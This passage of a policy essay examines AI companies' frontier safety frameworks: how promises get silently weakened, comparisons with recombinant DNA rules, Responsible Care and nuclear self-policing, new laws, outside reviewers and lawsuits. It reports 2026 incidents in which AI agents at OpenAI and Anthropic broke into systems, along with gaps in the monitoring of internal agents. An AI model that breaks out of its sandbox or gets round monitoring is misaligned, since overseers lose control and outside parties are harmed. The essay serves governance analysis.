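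| Strictest security for all Astra work | Possible Critical ability |
| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools | Possible Critical ability |
| Limited access to advanced hacking functions | Critical ability |

Judging by the dates, the break-in is the more likely cause of the training halt. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in. If the halt began within a few days of that, the two weeks were over or nearly over when the company reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published the halt's exact dates.

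The framework's failure to prevent gaps in monitoring before the break-in is stronger evidence. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had written in the framework that a model with High hacking ability could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk if it could get past "sandboxing or monitoring services". For that level, the framework also required safeguards against misbehaving models before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI had treated its models as High since February 2026, yet until the break-in it monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, and left out some of the training and other runs in which models used tools.

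The framework might have led OpenAI to extend its monitoring once Astra came along, even without an accident. The company points out that it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The rule was enough to prompt that change without an accident. But those measures dealt mainly with customers who might misuse a model, and OpenAI could add them without shutting down its own research for two weeks.

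The people responsible for the framework may also have been in a weaker position by the summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the company broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks in the same month as its worst security incident, and a few weeks before it needed the group's judgement on Astra.

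An accident alone doesn't guarantee a pause either. In late July, Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models, but its policy no longer contained a general duty to stop. In August it told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. A month later it concluded that its models had acted recklessly in the break-ins.

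OpenAI's accident was also far more public, so we can't conclude from the contrast that a written rule made the difference. The framework is probably why Astra got special treatment, and it probably gave OpenAI a threshold and a name for it that the company could use overnight. Hugging Face had more to do with the halt in training and the monitoring of other models.

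## How can decay be told from sensible revision?

AI companies have loosened many of the promises in their safety frameworks, but that alone doesn't show the precautions have decayed. People adopt a precaution ahead of need because of a forecast, so they should change it when the forecast changes. An organisation that kept every early rule would end up with the safety clutter that Rae's group described.

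Early rules tend to be strict, because people who don't know how big a danger is usually leave a generous margin. As they learn more, they should expect to loosen more rules than they tighten. Suppose a sensible organisation that revises an early rule loosens it 80 per cent of the time, and a self-serving one 90 per cent. Someone who starts with even odds on which kind an organisation is, and then sees it loosen a rule, should be only 53 per cent confident that it is self-serving (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)).

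Loosening a rule is stronger evidence of decay if the danger has grown since the organisation wrote it. If a sensible organisation would then loosen the rule only 30 per cent of the time, the probability of decay rises to 75 per cent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.3)). So what people learned between the two versions matters a great deal. This is unusually easy to trace for genetic engineering, because American biologists wrote strict rules for a danger nobody had seen and then spent years relaxing them in public.

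### The rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They often put the result, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared they might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

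About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match it to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later in the year of the meeting, reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement. One of the dissenters, Stanley Cohen, objected that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

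NIH funded most of this research, and in June 1976 it turned the agreement into detailed guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes four levels of containment. Level-one laboratories handled organisms that scientists considered harmless, while level-four laboratories needed airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH funding.

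Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could turn into an epidemic germ. But NIH had not written a procedure for changing the guidelines, and the first revision took until January 1979.

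By then NIH had given its critics several chances to object. Its advisory committee held a workshop in 1977 to bring together the old and new evidence about the bacteria, then rewrote the whole text. NIH published this draft, held a two-day hearing, and revised the draft after critics challenged some of the containment levels. In July 1978, it published the next draft with a paper setting out the director's decisions, then held another hearing and reviewed 170 letters.

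Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, follows the later steps:

| Date | What NIH changed or kept |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments it now judged harmless and lowered containment for others |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for some experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more host organisms |
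| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and kept advance review for certain experiments |

The last step could easily have been to make the guidelines voluntary. In 1981, two scientists proposed a voluntary code with no penalties, but a working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory. As the old danger faded, a possible new task emerged for the committee. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, another working group recommended in 1983 that the committee help oversee early research on transferring genes into human patients, and NIH published a proposal to that effect in January 1984.

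The National Library of Medicine notes that NIH eased the requirements for *E. coli* after no experiment had done any harm. That is weak evidence by itself, because laboratories had carried out the experiments under containment, which could explain the lack of harm even if the bacterium was dangerous. The infection experts' knowledge was more useful because it concerned whether the strain could spread if it escaped. Still, NIH did not propose its programme for assessing the risks until April 1979, three months after the first relaxation took effect.

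The people who decided also had some stake in the outcome. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned that NIH would have a conflict of interest if it regulated research it also paid for. In 1978, the government partly met this objection by adding 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists, and by giving a cabinet secretary the power to appoint members. Fredrickson had doubts about the lay members but came to support the change.

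But the NIH director still made the final decision, and scientists who wanted to do the research had a lot of influence. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a private association of scientists, helped to shape the American guidelines and later to dismantle them. The organization's members had worried from the start about falling behind the United States.

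### Were the first rules a mistake?

In 1982, Johnson reported a widespread belief that scientists had exaggerated the risk. The rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. A new European laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-risk containment facility that soon became obsolete as countries relaxed their rules. Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working time between 1976 and 1978.

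Fredrickson nevertheless defended the early caution, arguing that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason to be careful and that scientists should respond the same way next time. The guidelines may also have prevented more rigid rules. Several towns were considering their own restrictions, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, though none became law. A statute would probably have been much harder to relax than guidelines that NIH could rewrite. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) also cites the history of the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

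In his 1991 essay, Fredrickson insisted that nobody should judge the Asilomar meeting by whether the feared disasters came. This is fair, since the people who voted in 1975 could not have known that they wouldn't. But they could have consulted more infection experts, and NIH could have included a procedure for revising the rules. Those were mistakes even by the standards of the time, and they made the precautions more burdensome than necessary. The pause was much easier to justify because it was voluntary, covered only some experiments, and lasted about half a year.

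In the revised guidelines, NIH corrected the second mistake. It had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in an open meeting. The guidelines also allowed for the rules to be abolished once nobody needed them.

### What AI companies leave out of their announcements

In contrast, AI companies from the beginning gave themselves the power to revise their frameworks, and outsiders often struggle to tell what they have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 instances of commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company had to disclose, or what followed from a result.

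Zhu then looked at the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu classed a change as silent if someone who read only that account would not learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Sometimes a company named the general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu counted these cases as silent in the strict rate but not in the lenient one.

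Companies had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64 per cent counted as silent under the strict definition and 30 per cent under the lenient one. So for about a third of the changes, a reader would know roughly where to look but not what to look for. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI had published no account of its changes.

A long explanation doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is more than 14,000 words long and gives its reasons for dropping the promise to pause, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent by the strict definition. For instance, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. For version 3.1, it published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit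 marked. Zhu found five material changes in it, four of them weakenings. With only Anthropic's two written summaries, two of the five would have been silent.

One of the silent changes was to the promise to pause, which Anthropic had begun to soften well before 2026. In the October 2024 version, if the company could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two senior officers could approve temporary measures. The company still promised to pause some training until its security was good enough. Zhu found no mention of the softer wording in Anthropic's account of that revision.

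Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 75 per cent of cases they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. But they also added 173 new commitments, and with those included, weakenings and removals make up about 48 per cent of all the changes. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving those mixed cases out lowers the 75 per cent to 70.

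On the strict definition, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient definition, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about equally likely to leave a subject out altogether whether they had weakened or strengthened a promise, but they were vaguer about the promises they had weakened.

Zhu thinks this pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that display one thing and do another better than it fits Vaughan's structural secrecy. Structural secrecy would explain gaps in the record, but not why those gaps favour the company. But Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures.

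These figures are less exact than they look. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and some of the documents were Anthropic's own. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed fairly well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether the company had announced it. The lenient rate was 53 per cent before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, although the strict rate hardly changed. The sample of eight pairs is also very small. Nobody has done the same analysis for banks or nuclear power stations, so we don't know whether 64 per cent is unusual.

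### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have been used this way, and progress must have accelerated substantially "from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

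Suppose AI progress ran at 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024 and at 15 points a year afterwards. Under the old wording, a rate of 20 would fairly clearly cross the threshold, because it is double the baseline. Under the new wording, one person might take 15 as the historical rate and wait until progress reached 30. Another might keep 10 as the baseline, decide that a 50% increase is substantial, and conclude that progress had already crossed the threshold. The new wording could be stricter or looser, and outsiders cannot tell which reading the company will adopt.

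The "e.g." made the doubling only an example, so the old threshold was never a firm cutoff. DeepMind may also have decided that nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to justify a number. But Anthropic kept a base period, 2018 to 2024, in its own version of this threshold, so a company can at least specify a baseline.

Dropping "can" may matter more than dropping the number. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold by being able to speed up research, even if no one had yet used it to do so. Read literally, the new wording requires the acceleration to have happened already, which turns a precaution ahead of need into a response to something under way.

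### Does a better text mean a safer company?

A company can also change its behaviour without editing its framework, and vague wording makes this easier. Stelling and colleagues give an example from the same DeepMind revision. In version 2.0, the company's safety case for a model "will be updated" as testers learn more, while in version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary". The newer wording would let DeepMind stop updating its safety cases without revising the framework again.

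Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for a version of its framework that it has since replaced, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of the companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices.

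But these scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that the text may differ from what companies do. Depending on what it publishes, a company can score better or worse than its conduct deserves. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's abilities and tests. OpenAI had the opposite gap in the autumn of 2026, when its practice was stricter than its written rules.

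### Four things to ask about a looser rule

It helps to look first at the reason for the change, which should be one that somebody else can check. NIH relaxed its rules partly because K-12 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, a claim that anyone who knew about infections could dispute. Saying that a threshold has been "sharpened" gives no reason for changing it.

A good reason for the biggest change can distract readers from smaller ones, so they also need a list of every change. NIH's amendments, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (1995), list the sections and appendices they alter. A redline is even easier to produce, but readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they loosen the rule.

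The hardest part is finding out whether anything still serves the old rule's purpose. When NIH proposed in 2018 to stop collecting certain reports on gene therapy trials, it argued that other rules already required the same information, a claim that a sceptic could check.

Anthropic's testing schedule shows how to run this check on an AI framework. The old rule, which required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, was meant to stop a model from passing the danger point between two tests. Zhu notes that version 3.0 dropped this trigger and that Anthropic's announcement did not mention it. Up to six months can now pass between Risk Reports. If effective compute grew tenfold in that time, a model that started just below the old alarm, at a sixth of the danger point, would reach about 1.7 times the danger point (10/6). Anthropic would have to catch this through its rules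 for updating an assessment between reports.

The last thing to check is who approved the change and whether they gained from it. An organisation can rarely find a judge who knows the subject well and has no stake in it. NIH didn't, but it made scientists who had a stake argue their case in public, before a committee that included outsiders. AI companies mostly decide for themselves, so their reasons and lists deserve a closer look, especially when a rule is about to work against their interests.

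xAI's August 2025 revision of its framework looks bad by all four standards. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August, it published a final version without the draft's thresholds. Those thresholds may have been badly chosen, but xAI published no explanation that would let anyone check.

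## What makes a company keep a promise it can rewrite?

When xAI published its framework without the thresholds that had been in its draft, nobody outside the company could make it restore them. Outsiders can't enforce most other promises in frontier safety frameworks either. The company decides what each promise means and whether it has kept it, and it can change the wording if keeping the promise becomes too burdensome.

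The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but fears the man will go to the police. The prisoner promises not to. Both men know that he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free, so the kidnapper can't safely let him go. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess a secret the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. If he has no such secret, he could do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then threaten to reveal it.

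The prisoner gains by giving up his freedom to change his mind. Schelling saw the same advantage in a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that wants to borrow needs its creditors to be able to take it to court, because nobody would lend money to a company that could ignore its debts.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can have this problem. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't protect them if they do. Once families live there, however, its best choice is to build a dam. People foresee this and build the houses. The government makes a sensible choice at each point, yet it would have done better if it couldn't change its mind.

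Anthropic argued in 2026 that a pause by one company would do little good, and this argument has a similar structure. It may be right, but if anyone could have predicted in 2023 that Anthropic would find it persuasive when the time came, the promise to pause was never worth much.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years.

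### What a promise costs when it falls due

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to delay any launch that needs better safeguards. While its models are weak, it only has to run the tests, which cost $0.5 million a year. When a model becomes capable enough to need better safeguards, the company has to delay the launch by three months and loses $500 million in sales.

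If the company quietly breaks the promise, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody proves it. The company would then pay a fine of $1 million and lose $50 million as customers and staff left, so the expected cost of breaking the promise is $25.5 million (0.5 × (1 + 50)). The company can also rewrite the promise openly, in which case it pays no fine but loses $20 million from bad publicity.

| What the company does | Cost far from the threshold | Cost at the threshold |
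|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | $0.5 million | $500 million |
| Breaks it quietly | $25.5 million | $25.5 million |
| Rewrites it openly | $20 million | $20 million |

When a company is well below the threshold, keeping the promise is by far the easiest choice, so the company may build up a perfect record over several years. That record is weak evidence of what it will do when keeping the promise could jeopardize a launch.

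At the threshold, rewriting the promise is the cheapest option, and a bigger fine for breaking it doesn't change that. A fine of $950 million would make breaking the promise cost as much as keeping it (0.5 × (950 + 50) = 500), but the company could still rewrite it first for $20 million.

A compulsory wait between announcing a weaker rule and applying it would change the result. If the wait were a year, the company would have to delay the launch anyway, and announcing the change would bring its total cost to $520 million. But the company would also have to obey a foolish rule for a year, much as American biologists had to put up with the first recombinant DNA rules while NIH revised them.

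The example assumes the company cares only about money. If its leaders valued avoiding the danger at more than $480 million, they would keep the promise without outside pressure. Many people at AI companies care about the danger, but a promise that depends on this may fail if the people in charge change their minds or leave.

### The chemical industry polices itself

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14 per cent of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless company could hurt the others.

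The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required companies to take certain actions but did not specify the results. For instance, a company had to show "ongoing reduction of wastes", and could have done so by using less paper in its offices.

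Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from before the programme began until 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that the US government had required from factories since 1987. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

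They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had cut their emissions more slowly.

The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in their sector. Membership could protect them after an accident, because they could show that they had followed the industry's accepted practice. It also made it harder for outsiders to tell which companies deserved pressure, since good and bad ones now displayed the same commitment.

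A simple comparison could mislead, because dirtier companies may differ in ways that also affect how fast they improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have directly affected pollution at a particular plant. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent.

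The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Both results depend on assumptions about why companies joined, which nobody can fully test, but both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's plant and may kill its workers, so managers have good reason to use what they learn about preventing one. By contrast, much of the benefit of cutting pollution goes to people downwind. Companies may have kept the parts of the promise that served their own interests and neglected the rest.

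The industry eventually added some of what was missing. It created a system for disciplining members that fell short, and from 2005 it required every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King saw signs of improvement, reporting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he relied on an article published in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it isn't much evidence of what certification achieved. He also credits his own research with helping to bring about the changes, which gives him some reason to view them favorably.

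### When self-policing works

Companies are more likely to police themselves properly when someone else is also watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations and report them, in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of them followed through.

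Factories were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor record of obeying the law, or if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they mainly wanted the threat to go away. Inspections and threats were not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of this. Still, the pattern suggests that voluntary promises work best alongside ordinary inspection, and that the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep them.

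The American nuclear industry is probably the best example of successful self-policing. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

INPO's teams include engineers from other companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like. The institute grades each plant and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is very embarrassing. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

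Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO could also turn to the Commission, which had the power to close plants. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its findings on a plant to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

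The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because every company believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after INPO began work, but the Commission was tightening its own rules during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline INPO caused.

AI developers lack several of these advantages. Most American power companies had local monopolies in the 1980s, so an engineer could teach another company how to run its plant more safely without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. No American agency licenses AI models as the Commission licenses reactors, so an AI version of INPO would have no regulator to turn to if embarrassing a company didn't change its behavior.

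### What the law now requires of AI developers

California was the first American state to make developers keep their own safety promises. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes a similar duty. The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, which developers can show they meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three.

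| Law | When it applies | A deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | From January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

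For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.5 billion. If the company in the earlier example faced a $1.5 billion fine, quietly breaking its promise would have an expected cost of $775 million (0.5 × ($1,500 million + $50 million)), compared with $500 million for keeping it. These are maximum fines, though, and a regulator might impose much less.

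European rules also make it harder for a developer to escape a promise by rewriting it. Among other things, the Code requires developers to define tiers of risk in their frameworks by what a model can do, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might develop a model that goes beyond the highest tier already reached. A developer that removed all this would no longer be following the Code, and would have to show another way that it was complying with the Act.

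SB 53 mostly lets the company decide what its framework says. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will apply, but the law does not say how safe a model must be. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. Zhu's study of silent changes notes that the company does not have to list every commitment it altered.

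Enforcement has barely begun. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated this model as having High hacking ability. According to Fortune, the group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place.

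OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that, but it had written the ambiguous wording that now helped its defence.

### Does punishing broken promises reward vague ones?

A promise to stop training within 24 hours of a certain test result is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." If the law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, the most specific framework will carry the greatest legal risk, so lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording.

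Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say. They also note that nobody yet knows what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

The law can't be the main cause of the vagueness they found, because companies had written many of these frameworks before California passed it. Companies have other reasons to be vague, including uncertainty about what future models will do. It is too early to tell whether frameworks have become vaguer since breaking them became illegal.

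Two companies have responded by writing a second document. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53 and describes as meeting "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further than the law.

The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is milder in places than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework sets out when OpenAI should halt development of a model, whereas the legal document commits the company to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It covers use inside the company only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

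Anthropic has a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind. He says it contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). That would be a serious omission, since models inside a company caused the break-ins of 2026. The document's history is also hard to trace. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them.

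Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

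Costly choices are good evidence that a company's current leaders care about more than profit. In the earlier example, leaders like that might keep the promise even at $500 million. But past sacrifices don't bind anyone. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026, so its leaders may soon have to explain such choices to many more investors.

The case for having two documents is reasonable. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a fine, a company would promise only what it was certain to achieve. Karnofsky found that public goals worked best when they were ambitious, and a separate voluntary document gives a company a place for such goals. However, the company then faces the fewest consequences for breaking its most ambitious promises.

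The law still partly covers them, however, because SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that advertised a voluntary rule while ignoring it might break this provision, although the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that rewrote its rule would normally avoid a violation, because it would no longer be claiming to follow the old one.

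### Outside reviewers

A fine or a loss of reputation deters a company only if somebody can discover that it has broken its word. In the earlier example, the chance of discovery was 50 per cent. For a promise about what happens inside a company, such as how it monitors its own models, the chance may be close to zero unless outsiders are allowed in.

METR has had unusually good access to Anthropic. METR's early *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

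METR then examined the next Risk Report, from August. In the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

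If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, a company with a veto could save it for when it really needs it.

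Amodei had promised in September 2026 to go further and give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In November, METR published two reports based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. A company has reason to be lenient when judging whether its models have crossed its own thresholds, so a second opinion from people who have seen the internal evidence is valuable.

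Other people can't easily check that second opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it had to leave out. This compromise is sensible if the evidence would help competitors, but readers now have to trust METR's account of the evidence rather than Anthropic's.

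Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

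The last point is the hardest to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The first two objections are weaker evidence that METR is biased, since METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, and reviewers who wanted to please the company would probably not have called its report inadequate.

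An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) arranged independent measurements at the same plants and found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, whereas the auditors had reported 7 per cent. At randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

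The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke, but Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI evaluators are in a comparable position. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of auditing is scientifically premature, because AI companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop such methods.

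Outside reviewers can still catch simpler failures while that science develops. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring the AI agents it used internally.

A company also has to use the outside checks it has created. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it.

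### What a court can do

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation.

Such a claim gives a company less reason to write a vague framework, because the state can argue that the safeguards were inadequate whatever OpenAI had promised. But a lawyer could also use the warning in OpenAI's framework that a model might get past its containment to argue that the company foresaw the danger. If courts accept that argument, other companies may become reluctant to write down what worries them.

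On the other hand, a company that foresees a danger and takes good precautions can show them to a judge, and staying silent about the danger won't help much if it was obvious to everyone in the field.

Lawsuits also come after the harm. That was tolerable for Hugging Face, which survived the break-in. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. If an accident would cost the public $2 trillion and the company is worth $500 billion, its owners stand to lose only a quarter of that cost.

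### Staff who object

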